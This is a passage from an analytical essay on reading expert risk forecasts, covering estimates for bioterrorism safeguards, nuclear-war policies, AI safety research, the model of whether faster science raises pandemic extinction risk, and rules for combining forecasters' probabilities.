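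The 0.4% is the estimated risk if the full package of safeguards is adopted, however likely that is. An expert who thinks there is a 30% chance of the full package, and who otherwise expects a risk of 1.25%, should expect an overall risk of 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 1.25%, or about 1%. Most of the reduction in risk disappears, even though the expert still considers the safeguards just as effective.

The starting figure of 0.3% is a poor guide to what the same experts would say now, because the condition attached to the 1.5% has been met. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts wouldn't necessarily all say 1.5%, though. Some may have treated success on the test as a sign of other abilities, which they could now check for directly in a model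 that has passed.

A separate calculation gives similar figures. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to model attacks by individuals acting alone. If AI enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the increase of 0.85 percentage points). Because the model relies partly on expert judgement, the agreement is weaker support than two independent methods would give.

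Neither result applies to existential catastrophe. Extinction would kill tens of thousands of times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Safeguards that stop amateurs may also do little to stop a state weapons programme, which might account for far more of the extreme risk.

### Six policies against nuclear war

The fullest attempt to measure both effect and adoption concerns nuclear weapons. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The catastrophe was the death of more than 10 million people from nuclear weapons within five years, at some point before 2045. The median expert gave it a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. In a second round, nearly all of them estimated the risk if governments adopted each of six policies, and then the chance of adoption, with and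 without $500 million for a non-profit group working to bring the policy about. These are the experts' medians:

| Policy | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction, in points | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis link between leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 0.85 | 15% | 25% |
| Reviews by every nuclear-armed state of how its weapons could go off by accident or mistake | 20% | 0.5 | 15% | 30% |
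| Joint risk assessment for AI in nuclear command, and a halt to high-risk uses | 20% | 0.5 | 20% | 30% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 20% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 0.05 | 6.5% | 10% |
| Treaty ending production of material for bombs | 9% | 0.01 | 5% | 6.5% |
| All six together | 50% | 2 | – | – |

As with annual risks, the absolute reduction has to be calculated for each respondent before taking the median, which is how Williams and her co-authors did it. Multiplying the median relative reduction by the 5% baseline can mislead, because the medians come from different people. For the test ban treaty, it gives 0.5 percentage points, ten times the median absolute reduction. Some 39% of the experts thought the treaty would make no difference, and others expected a sizeable relative reduction but started from a tiny risk,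 so they expected only a tiny absolute benefit.

Mislabelled estimates also cause mistakes. The study's summary reports that the superforecasters gave the crisis link and the accident reviews a median "relative risk of 15% and 10%". Those figures are the relative reductions in risk, and the relative risks in the full table are 0.85 and 0.9. A reader who took the summary literally would think that a crisis link removes 85% of the danger instead of 15%.

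The last row of the table shows how people think the policies interact. Adding the experts' six relative reductions gives 94%, which would almost eliminate the risk. Multiplying the six relative risks, as if each policy removed its share of whatever the others left, gives a reduction of about 65%. The experts' median for all six together was 50%, so they seem to have expected some overlap, which is plausible because a crisis link and an accident review both guard against false alarms. The superforecasters' median was 42%, slightly more than the 36% obtained by multiplying their figures. These calculations again use medians, but they suggest that a policy's value depends on what else governments adopt, so an organiser who asks about one policy should say what to assume about the others.

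The estimated reduction in risk is much smaller once the chance of adoption is included. For the crisis link, the median expert estimated that $500 million would raise the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points. Multiplying that by the 0.85-point effect gives a reduction of about 0.085 points, a tenth of what the policy would achieve if its adoption were certain. For the superforecasters, the reduction is about 0.008 points. These rough figures are slightly too high, because the question about adoption allowed three more years than the question about effect, and a policy adopted later has less time to lower the risk before 2045.

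Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. Much of the value of preventing nuclear war may come from preventing the largest wars, which could kill far more than 10 million people, and they didn't ask about those separately. They also acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint and included few that would appeal to people who think stronger arsenals deter war. Few participants had direct experience of Russia, China or the Koreas, whose cooperation several of the policies need. Experts with more years in the field tended to expect less from the policies.

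Eight percent of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk, mostly because it might slow the American response or make deterrence less credible.

### When a safeguard is only a sign

Participants in the nuclear survey were to count only what a policy would cause and ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world. Most surveys leave out this instruction. An arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, for example, might lower the risk by limiting the number of weapons. It would also be a sign that the two countries were getting on better, which would lower anyone's forecast of the risk even if the agreement itself did nothing.

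The size of this effect can be surprising. Suppose relations are equally likely to turn out good or bad, with a 2% risk of war if they are good and 8% if they are bad. The countries sign a treaty with 80% probability if relations are good and 10% if they are bad, and the treaty has no effect whatever. Then

P(war given treaty) = (0.8 × 2% + 0.1 × 8%) / (0.8 + 0.1) = 2.7%

P(war given no treaty) = (0.2 × 2% + 0.9 × 8%) / (0.2 + 0.9) = 6.9%

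Both are correct conditional probabilities, and together they make a useless treaty look as if it cuts the risk by 61%. Statisticians distinguish such probabilities from P(war given do(treaty)), where "do" means that someone brings the treaty about without changing anything that came before it. In this example, the probability of war is 5% whether or not someone intervenes in this way.

The bias can also make restrictions look less effective than they are. If governments restrict AI only after a frightening incident, the worlds with restrictions will on average be more dangerous than those without. A forecaster who believes that restrictions help could therefore still give a higher risk "if governments restrict AI".

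The standing panel's experts put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These are ordinary conditional forecasts, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because of a war over chips, or because the technology turned out to be harder than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute described the comparison as only partially identifying the risk that rapid progress adds.

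The panel's median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, a US directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but it didn't count because the models had already been released. Nobody asked the panel how much such a restriction would lower the risk of catastrophe, so the 50% can't be converted into an estimate of risk reduction.

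### What AI safety research might avert

In 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed about 117 people working on AI safety, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. The other asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

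According to its notes, the question about research compares the real future with one where ten thousand top researchers had 200 years to work on safety before advanced AI arrived. Nobody could run such a programme, so the question comes close to asking how much of the problem research could solve. The answer is a single number for the difference between the two futures, so a low answer could mean either that the danger is small or that research alone would not remove much of it. One respondent gave about 2% both for too little research and for AI failing to do what people intended, and evidently saw little danger. Another gave 20% for the first and 90% for the second, on the grounds that research was necessary but that a great many other things had to go right too.

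In their comments, respondents gave reasons why research alone might not be enough. Developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, safe systems might always be less capable and lose out to dangerous ones, or the problem might be impossible to solve. One respondent's answer depended on whether the ten thousand researchers would build the system themselves or hand a blueprint to somebody else. Answers also differed by affiliation. On the question about AI not doing what people intended, the mean was 80% among respondents from the organiser's own institute and 28% among those who named another organisation.

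A slightly earlier survey did collect a pair of forecasts. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports replies from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers surveyed in August 2020. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. They also estimated the chance if people sympathetic to effective altruism and two related movements did no further work on AI safety and governance, and nothing else important changed. For that case, the median was 25% and the mean was 32%.

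The estimated reduction in risk from this work is 15 points using the medians and 9 using the means. The 9 is the better summary if the same people answered both questions, because the difference between the means is then the average of their individual differences, while the difference between the medians may not match anyone's estimate. Many of the respondents were judging the value of work like their own. The result also covers everything those movements would do, so it can't be used to estimate what another hundred researchers would add.

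The same survey suggests a limit on how far technical research could lower the risk. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, the median respondent gave a 50% chance to three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals, and the rest to war, deliberate misuse and other causes. For that respondent, a programme that prevented all three scenarios and did nothing else would cut the risk from AI by at most half. The reduction might be smaller, because another kind of catastrophe could follow in place of some of those averted. But understanding AI systems better could also make misuse easier to prevent, which would raise the limit. The respondents weren't confident in their estimates, and rated their certainty at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

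Newer estimates of the chance that alignment research will succeed in time are hard to find. People at the February 2026 summit disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether getting AI systems to do the research is a real strategy or only a hope, but their disagreement doesn't give us a probability of success. Christiano thinks no single approach has better than even odds, but this is one person's judgement of each approach separately.

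To estimate the chance that research produces a working safety method in time, a panel would need to forecast both when the method will arrive and when the AI that needs it will arrive. Suppose a panellist thinks such AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2035 or 2045, and gives a 20%, 50% and 80% chance that a method exists by those years. The chance of having one in time is the average, 50%, even if the panellist is nearly certain that a method can be found eventually. A research programme that raised the three chances to 30%, 60% and 85% would lift the average to 58%. Delaying the 2030 arrival to 2035, with no extra research spending, would lift it to 60%. Asking only "will alignment research succeed?" would miss the benefit of delay, which can be as large as that of research. None of these figures is the chance of survival, because people would still have to use the method.

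### Counting the response twice

A published risk estimate can be multiplied by the chance that humanity fails to deal with the risk only if the estimate assumes no response. Few estimates do, and multiplying the others this way is a common mistake.

Ord's total of 1 in 6 already allows for people taking the risks more seriously. He explains in *The Precipice* that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and resources would stay at their present level. He compares the century to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove before pulling the trigger. Two chambers out of six is 1 in 3, so in this picture the expected response halves the risk. Someone who starts from 1 in 6 and halves it again for the response gets 1 in 12, which counts the response twice.

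The 1 in 3 assumes business as usual, which includes everything people were already doing, so it isn't the risk with no response at all. It also covers all the dangers together. Doubling Ord's 1 in 10 for AI to get a business-as-usual figure would assume that he expects the response to work equally well against every danger, and the roulette comparison doesn't show that he does.

Suppose a new programme would halve the total risk compared with not having it, and Ord's 1 in 6 already includes an 80% chance that it goes ahead. If p₀ is the risk without the programme, then 1 in 6 equals 0.8 × p₀/2 + 0.2 × p₀. The risk is therefore about 27.8% without the programme and 13.9% with it. Guaranteeing the programme would lower the risk from 16.7% to 13.9%. Halving the published figure would give 8.3%, making the reduction look three times as large as it is. An organiser can avoid this error by asking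 each respondent which efforts to reduce the risk they assumed in their figure, and how likely they thought each one was.

Research can also lower an estimate of risk without averting anything. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gives two reasons why the existential risk from climate change now looks smaller than it did when he wrote *The Precipice*. The first is that emissions are on a lower path than the worst projections, partly because people acted. The second is that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The new range lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming but did not make the climate any safer.

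Forecasters can't lower their estimate of a risk in advance just because research might show it to be smaller than they think. If someone puts a risk at 10% and expects a study to show that it is really either 5% or 15%, they must consider the two results equally likely, or their estimate should not have been 10%. The study lowers the expected risk only if people would act on what it finds, for example by cutting emissions faster after a result of 15%. Anyone asking experts about the value of research therefore has to let them count those actions, but tell them not to count the possibility that the risk will turn out to be smaller than they think.

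## Working out from risk forecasts whether faster science lowers the risk

Funders choose a vaccine programme because it should lower a risk, but they choose most science for other reasons, and speeding up all of it may bring a hazard forward along with its remedy. Clancy, an economist who ran a grant programme for making science more productive, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. Suppose better peer review makes science 10% faster, so that after ten years the world is a year ahead. A cheap kit that lets anyone engineer a pandemic virus, due in year 10, now arrives in year 9. If AI that can explain how to defend against such viruses still arrives in year 10, the kit is available for a year before the defence is.

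Forecasters in the XPT weren't asked to estimate the risk of extinction both with and without faster science, which would have settled whether faster science lowers it. Clancy's report on the returns to science, drafted in 2023 and revised in May 2024, tries to estimate the difference with a model. It covers engineered pandemics but not the risk from AI, because companies drive progress in AI more than academic science does.

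### The dangerous period and its annual risk

Clancy expects a sudden rise in pandemic risk, after which the annual risk stays at the higher level until the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict the future. He puts the chance of such a change at 2% a year, made up of 1.6 points for transformative AI, 0.3 for a break in economic growth and 0.08 for extinction from other causes. The dangerous period therefore lasts about 50 years on average.

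The annual extinction risk in that period comes from a question that the XPT's organisers asked after the tournament.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that engineered pathogens cause extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| The same, if neither AI nor another disaster transforms the world first | 0.01% | 1.43% |
| Assumed start of the dangerous period | 2038 | 2037 |
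| Annual extinction risk from then on | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |

The last row spreads the risk evenly over the 63 years to 2100. For the experts, the annual risk is 1 − (1 − 0.0143)^(1/63) = 0.0002286, or 0.02286%. (One passage of the report prints 0.00385%, but its tables and conclusions use 0.02286%.) Clancy assumes that nobody can yet build a virus capable of ending humanity, so all the risk falls after the start date, which makes delaying the period look more valuable.

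The experts' estimate of annual risk is 143 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' estimate is fragile, because their median probability of extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.1% before the tournament, ten times their later median.

### What a year of science is worth

To value science, Clancy compares a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year. People lose some income and health because of the pause, but it also delays the dangerous period by a year. Clancy assumes a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to benefit the average person, whereas an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks.

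If no pandemic can end civilisation, science would still be worth having unless the dangerous period raised everyone's annual chance of dying by more than about 0.13% to 0.15%. The forecasts imply increases well below that range: 0.0385% for the experts and 0.0021% for the superforecasters.

Extinction changes the calculation because it also destroys everything that would have come after the dangerous period. Clancy measures that later future in years of present global welfare, where one unit is a year of life for everyone now alive. On this scale his estimates make a year of science worth between 0.02 and 0.15 units, or roughly 8 to 53 days. The extra year of danger costs the annual extinction risk multiplied by the value of the later future. The two balance when

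value of the later future ≈ benefit of a year of science / annual extinction risk

For the experts, the lower estimate of the benefit gives 0.0214 / 0.0002286, or about 94 years. Clancy's full model gives 95.

| Break-even value of the later future, in years of present global welfare | Simple health model | More realistic health model |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' risk | 90,964 | 18,967 |
| Experts' risk | 472 | 95 |

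Faster science does more harm than good if the later future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years on the experts' forecasts, or 20,000 to 100,000 years on the superforecasters'. In the simple health model, a year of research speeds up population growth for ever. In the realistic model, which Clancy prefers, births stay constant and medical progress can slow down.

Whether 500 years is a lot depends on how much weight we give to people in the distant future. Suppose the population stays constant and incomes grow by 1% a year. At a discount rate of 0.2%, meaning each year counts for 0.2% less than the one before, Clancy's formula makes the later future worth about 1,750 years of present welfare. Faster science is then harmful on the experts' figures and beneficial on the superforecasters'. At a discount rate of 1.1%, the later future is worth about 130 years, and whether faster science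 is harmful on the experts' figures depends on the health model. With no discounting, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a population a billion times larger, lasting a billion years, adds a million years of welfare, which is more than any figure in the table.

In this version of the model, faster science always raises the risk of extinction, by one extra year of exposure. These results therefore show only whether the benefits are worth that added risk.

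### How much safer each year would have to become

Better science might also make the dangerous period less dangerous. A period of 50 years that starts a year early exposes people to about 2% more danger, so the annual risk has to fall by about 2% to make up for it. The exact condition in Clancy's appendix is

new annual risk / old annual risk < p × (1 − new annual risk)

where p is the yearly chance that the world doesn't leave its present course, here 98%.

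Clancy's main reason to expect some reduction in risk is that governments and large companies get new technologies years before small groups do, and few large organisations want to cause a pandemic. If technological capabilities grow at an annual rate g and small groups are T years behind, defenders have (1 + g)^T times as many capabilities as small groups. With a 20-year lag, that ratio is 1.49 at 2% growth and 1.81 at 3%, so faster progress widens the defenders' lead. AI could narrow that lead. If it gave small groups half of the capabilities they would otherwise wait for, the ratios would be only 1.20 and 1.29. The ratio also gives every capability equal weight, although one virus might defeat many defences.

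Clancy uses ordinary gains in life expectancy as a benchmark for the size of the reduction. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. He credits science with 56% of that rise, or 0.19 years, which corresponds to a 0.26% cut in the annual risk of death. If a year of better science cut the extinction risk by the same proportion, the cut would be about an eighth of the 2% needed. Science would still raise the risk of extinction overall, and the break-even values would go up by only about 17%.

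The 2% requirement follows directly from the assumed 2% chance of leaving the present course each year. The XPT forecasts that Clancy used to adjust the pandemic risks imply a much lower chance of leaving, 0.46% a year for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. With those figures, the annual risk would have to fall by just under 0.5% for the experts and about 0.05% for the superforecasters. The required fall is smaller because a longer dangerous period gives a lasting improvement more years to reduce the risk. The 0.26% benchmark is still too small with the experts' figure, but it is more than enough with the superforecasters', and better science would then lower the risk of extinction.

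Clancy thinks the XPT's figures are too low to project over centuries, because the forecasts stop at 2100 and the world could change in other ways. That is reasonable, but it means whether faster science lowers or raises the risk depends on a guess about how long the present world will last.

### Getting through the danger sooner

So far, we have assumed that something outside ordinary science ends the dangerous period. If research produces the defences that end it, faster research could bring forward both its start and its end. Suppose that at the present pace the danger starts in 10 years and ends in 60.

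| What ends the danger | At the present pace | After a single one-year jump today | If science stays 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences from the same research | Years 10 to 60, 50 years | Years 9 to 59, 50 years | Years 9.1 to 54.5, 45.5 years |
| Something on its own timetable | Years 10 to 60, 50 years | Years 9 to 60, 51 years | Years 9.1 to 60, 50.9 years |

A one-time jump in scientific progress before the dangerous period starts doesn't shorten that period, even if research eventually ends the danger. To shorten it, the speed-up has to continue during the period. At the experts' annual risk, cutting the period from 50 years to 45.5 would lower the total chance of extinction from about 1.14% to 1.03%.

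Clancy's evidence that research would supply the defences comes from earlier epidemics. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received large funding increases in the 1980s, in response to AIDS, and again in the 2000s, when the government feared bioterrorism. Covid-19 led to more new clinical trials than a disease with its potential death toll would normally attract, and about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about it.

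This is good evidence that scientists and funders react quickly, but money and papers don't guarantee a remedy. Covid vaccines arrived within a year, while effective combination treatment for AIDS took about fifteen years from the first reported cases. People also have to survive a pandemic to react to it. The experts' forecasts imply that only about 4% of engineered pandemics in the dangerous period would end humanity, and the superforecasters' imply 0.2%, so a pandemic that humanity survives would probably come first and serve as a warning.

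Clancy also points to the forecasts for later in the century. Assuming that the world stays on its present course, the experts' estimate of the annual risk of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity falls from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% after 2050. The superforecasters' estimate falls only from 0.06% to 0.05%. The experts' drop of nearly 70% can't be read as a measure of what science contributes, because XPT forecasters were not asked why the risk would fall. The experts may have been thinking of vaccines, stricter control of laboratories, better policing or fewer people wanting to cause a pandemic.

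Part of the drop may also come from comparing the medians of so few experts, and from an adjustment that spreads the chance of an AI transformation evenly over the century. Even if every expert had attributed the whole drop to science, the forecast would still be for science at its expected speed, so it would not show how much sooner the drop would come if science went faster.

### A 6% chance that speed does harm

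Clancy finally gives his own probabilities for three conditions that would together make faster science do more harm than good. He gives a 25% chance that the experts, rather than the superforecasters, are right about the danger. If they are, he gives a 50% chance that the danger still depends on biological discoveries nobody has made, so that the pace of science can affect when it starts. He then gives a 50% chance that faster science can't end the danger sooner.

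25% × 50% × 50% = 6.25%

This is the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk, not the chance of extinction itself. Clancy calls the estimate's precision "a bit of a fiction".

The 25% weight on the experts reflects his reasons for trusting the superforecasters more, such as the likelihood that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes. But someone who is 75% sure of the superforecasters still has to take the experts' higher risk figure into account. Averaging the two annual risks with these weights gives about 0.0058%, a quarter of the experts' figure and 36 times the superforecasters'. The break-even value of the later future becomes roughly 500 to 2,400 years, much closer to the experts' range than to the superforecasters'.

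The second factor may be too high, judging by Clancy's own assumptions. If discoveries take 20 years to become technologies, a danger that begins in 2037 rests mainly on science from around 2017, which slowing science now can't delay. AI is also rapidly getting better at troubleshooting laboratory work, which suggests that the barrier now falling is lack of skill rather than lack of new biology. But a virus that could kill everyone is much harder to make than one that causes an epidemic, and it may require discoveries that nobody has made yet.

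The third factor has to hold in worlds where the experts are right, and one reason they might be right is that defence against engineered viruses is very difficult. Raising this factor to 75% gives 9.4% overall, or 28% for someone who also gives the experts a 75% chance of being right. The multiplication also leaves out a benefit in the other half of those worlds, which Clancy considers equally likely. There, faster science can bring safety sooner and may reduce a danger as large as the experts fear.

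Even a 6% chance of harm could outweigh the benefits of faster science if the harm is large enough. Clancy is reluctant to weigh that harm against the value of the future because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. If we count extinction against science only in that 6.25% of cases, and ignore any chance that speed brings safety sooner, a rough calculation gives a break-even value of the future of about 2,000 years of present welfare with the realistic health model and 9,600 with the simple one. The lower figure is only slightly above the 1,750 years that a discount rate of 0.2% implies.

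He recommends funding faster science and risk reduction as separate goals. This assumes that funders can at least sometimes identify protective research. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that they can to an extent, but that harmless-looking work has unexpected uses. For example, video games created demand for chips that process a lot of data in parallel, and those chips later made large language models possible.

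### Growth and survival in economic models

Economists have studied the same problem for technology as a whole. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), argued that faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chance of survival in the long run, because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. If a larger economy creates much more danger and research quickly runs into diminishing returns, the argument fails and a catastrophe may be unavoidable.

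A later version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, separates two kinds of danger. *State risk* comes from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, and continues for as long as the world remains in that state. *Transition risk* comes from introducing new ones. For state risk, let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the rate of catastrophe at that level. Then

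cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

Faster progress lowers the total risk because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. In the worked example, the annual risk today is 0.1% and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. A ten-year leap in technology skips a decade of exposure and raises that chance to about 65.7%. Stopping progress altogether would make catastrophe eventually certain, because the same annual risk would continue for ever.

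Clancy's basic model gives the opposite answer for two reasons. It has no extinction risk from engineered viruses before 2037, so a leap today skips only safe years. Science also doesn't affect when the danger ends, so an earlier start makes the dangerous period longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result can reverse in such cases. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology makes the world more dangerous. The chance of survival is 14% if technology grows roughly with the square root of time, but zero if it grows with time to the power 1.5.

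Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more hopeful result depends on each doubling of consumption adding less to well-being than the one before. A rich society then eventually gives up enough consumption for the risk to fall towards zero, and it may survive indefinitely. Otherwise, even the best policy leaves catastrophe certain in the long run. The model also assumes that governments choose safety measures optimally, though they don't claim that real governments do.

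Faster science has an uncertain effect on transition risk. The economist Charles Jones's models, including a 2024 model of AI, treat each advance as a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. In these models, making the advances sooner doesn't change the total risk, but a society should stop at some point. If running many experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, faster progress raises the risk. Good policy can offset this when one safety measure covers all the experiments, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses, but not when every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

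Later work on AI is less favourable to speed. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that people should spend heavily on reducing extinction risk and in some cases should prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. When extra consumption loses its value quickly, their planner accepts very little extinction risk, however fast AI would make the economy grow. The preference that leads Trammell and Aschenbrenner's rich society to buy safety in this model also makes faster growth a poor reason to take a risk.

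Wealth might not make people safer in practice. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the prospect of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. For example, a steady yearly benefit is worth 50 times its annual amount at a 2% discount rate, but only 33 times if there is also a 1% annual chance of extinction. In a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter also points out that countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, no matter how rich they are.

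The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that growth can be too fast if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, although some growth is still safer than none as long as any existing technology is risky. 2PM takes this to mean that delay is itself the danger. But the safest rate could be above zero and still be lower than today's. To find out, forecasters would have to estimate how much of the risk comes from existing technologies and how much each new one would add. The XPT's questions didn't separate the two.

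## Combining many answers into one figure

Several of Clancy's conclusions depend on whether the calculation uses the experts' median or the superforecasters'. Disagreement within each group can be far larger than the gap between the medians. When 88 superforecasters in the XPT estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Most of the 29 AI experts answered between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but two gave far lower answers. The AI experts' answers for extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude.

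In Grilo's annual figures for extinction from AI, the highest risk was still 489,000 times the lowest after removing the zeros and the top and bottom 5%, so a few extreme answers don't explain the spread. The mean annual risk was 0.12% and the median 0.013%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the answers instead of adding them, was 0.0055%. Two accurate summaries of the same answers could therefore differ by a factor of 22.

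### Seven results from one set of answers

Suppose five panellists put the risk of some catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the answers and divide by five | 12.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and the lowest, then average the rest | 3.7% |
| Accuracy weights | Average, with more weight for people with a better record (here the person who said 50% gets no weight and the others count equally) | 2.8% |
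| Median | Take the middle answer | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds and take the fifth root | 0.64% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | Multiply the five probabilities and take the fifth root | 0.55% |
| Extremised geometric mean of odds | Multiply the logarithm of the pooled odds by 1.5 | 0.05% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% is 1 to 9. For n people with odds o₁ to oₙ,

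pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^d, with d greater than 1

*Extremising* moves a forecast away from 50%, making small probabilities smaller and large ones larger. In the example, the pooled odds are about 1 to 155, and raising them to the power 1.5 gives about 1 to 1,930.

One person's estimate of 50% contributes 10 of the 12.2 percentage points in the arithmetic mean. If that estimate were 90%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 20.2%, while the geometric mean of odds would rise only from 0.64% to 0.99%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the most optimistic panellist's estimate were one in a billion instead of 0.001%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.10% and the arithmetic mean would stay at 12.2%. The median wouldn't change in either case.

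The geometric mean of probabilities is hard to recommend because its figures for catastrophe and no catastrophe may not add to 100%. For these panellists, it gives a 0.55% chance of catastrophe and an 85.1% chance of no catastrophe, which leaves more than 14% unaccounted for. Scaling both figures up until they add to 100% raises the chance of catastrophe to 0.64%, the same result as taking the geometric mean of odds.

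Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting experts by accuracy. Each expert also answers questions whose answers the organiser can check, as McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) explain in *Aggregating predictions from experts*. Experts whose stated probabilities match the outcomes get more weight, and anyone who scores below a cutoff gets none. McAndrew and colleagues reviewed the field and found no agreement on the best rule for combining predictions, and no accepted theory for deriving one.

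### What the panellists know in common

The right way to combine estimates depends on why people gave them, which can't be determined from the numbers alone. Suppose two experts both say 10%. If they read the same papers and reasoned the same way, the second answer adds nothing, and the combined figure should be 10%. But suppose both started at 1%, and each then found a separate piece of evidence that raised their estimate to 10%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 11, so the two together raise them from 1:99 to 121:99, and the combined figure should be 55%. If both had instead started at 50%, and separate evidence had lowered each estimate to 10%, the combined figure should be 1.2%.

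In *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2018), Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky proved how badly a rule can do without this background. In one example, two experts each hold half of a clue, and neither half is any use alone. Both say 50%, although together they could work out the answer for certain. The paper also studies a large group of experts who share a starting probability and each hold separate evidence of the same kind. Anyone who knew that starting probability could combine the answers correctly, but without it no rule can guarantee a result noticeably better than ignoring the experts and saying 50%. Real panels may be easier to combine than this worst case, but the result rules out a formula that works whatever the experts know.

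Extremising relies on such background knowledge. The teaching notes *Aggregating Forecasts* give the rule as the product of everyone's odds raised to the power α/n, where n is the number of forecasters and α measures how much independent information the group has. Five forecasters who say 40%, 50%, 60%, 75% and 75% have odds that multiply to 9 to 1. If they have no independent information, α is 1 and the rule gives the ordinary geometric mean of the odds, equivalent to about 61%. If all their information is independent, α is 5 and the rule gives 90%. With α at 2.5, the value Satopää and colleagues used in 2014, it gives 75%.

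For the five panellists in the table, an α of 5 would give about 1 in 89 billion, which is implausibly far below even the most optimistic answer. People who estimate existential risk mostly know the same arguments, so α should probably be close to 1.

Extremising away from 50% also assumes that people started at 50%. That may be reasonable for an election with two candidates, but it is a strange starting point for human extinction. If the panellists started from a risk of 1 in 10,000 and their evidence moved them up, the same factor of 1.5 should raise the pooled figure from 0.64% to 4.9%, about a hundred times the 0.05% produced by extremising away from 50%. Nobody has established the right starting point for an unprecedented catastrophe, so there is little basis for extremising in either direction.

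### Noise or rival pictures of the world

The choice between the two main averages depends on why the experts disagree. The geometric mean of odds makes sense if they are all interpreting the same evidence and each errs by some random factor, too high as often as too low. The arithmetic mean makes sense if they hold rival views of how the world works, one of which is roughly right.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears estimates of 1% and 10% from two experts and has no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is half of 1% plus half of 10%, which is the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. The choice between the two methods can matter much more when the estimates are further apart. If one mushroom guide gives a 50% chance that your mushroom is deadly and another gives one in a trillion,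 the geometric mean of odds is one in a million, which makes the mushroom sound safe to eat. The arithmetic mean is 25%, a risk that would lead most people to throw the mushroom away.

Each rule also fails a test that the other passes. Suppose one panellist gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity and pandemics 1%, and another gives the reverse. Both count any extinction under only one cause, so both put the total at 11%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% for each cause, which also adds up to 11%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% for each cause and, before rounding, a total of 6.5%, which neither panellist believes.

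The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better than the arithmetic mean. If all five panellists learn something that doubles their odds, the geometric mean doubles too, so the organiser gets the same result whether the answers are pooled before or after the panellists update. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first and then doubling the odds gives 21.8%, while pooling after everyone has updated gives 17.4%.

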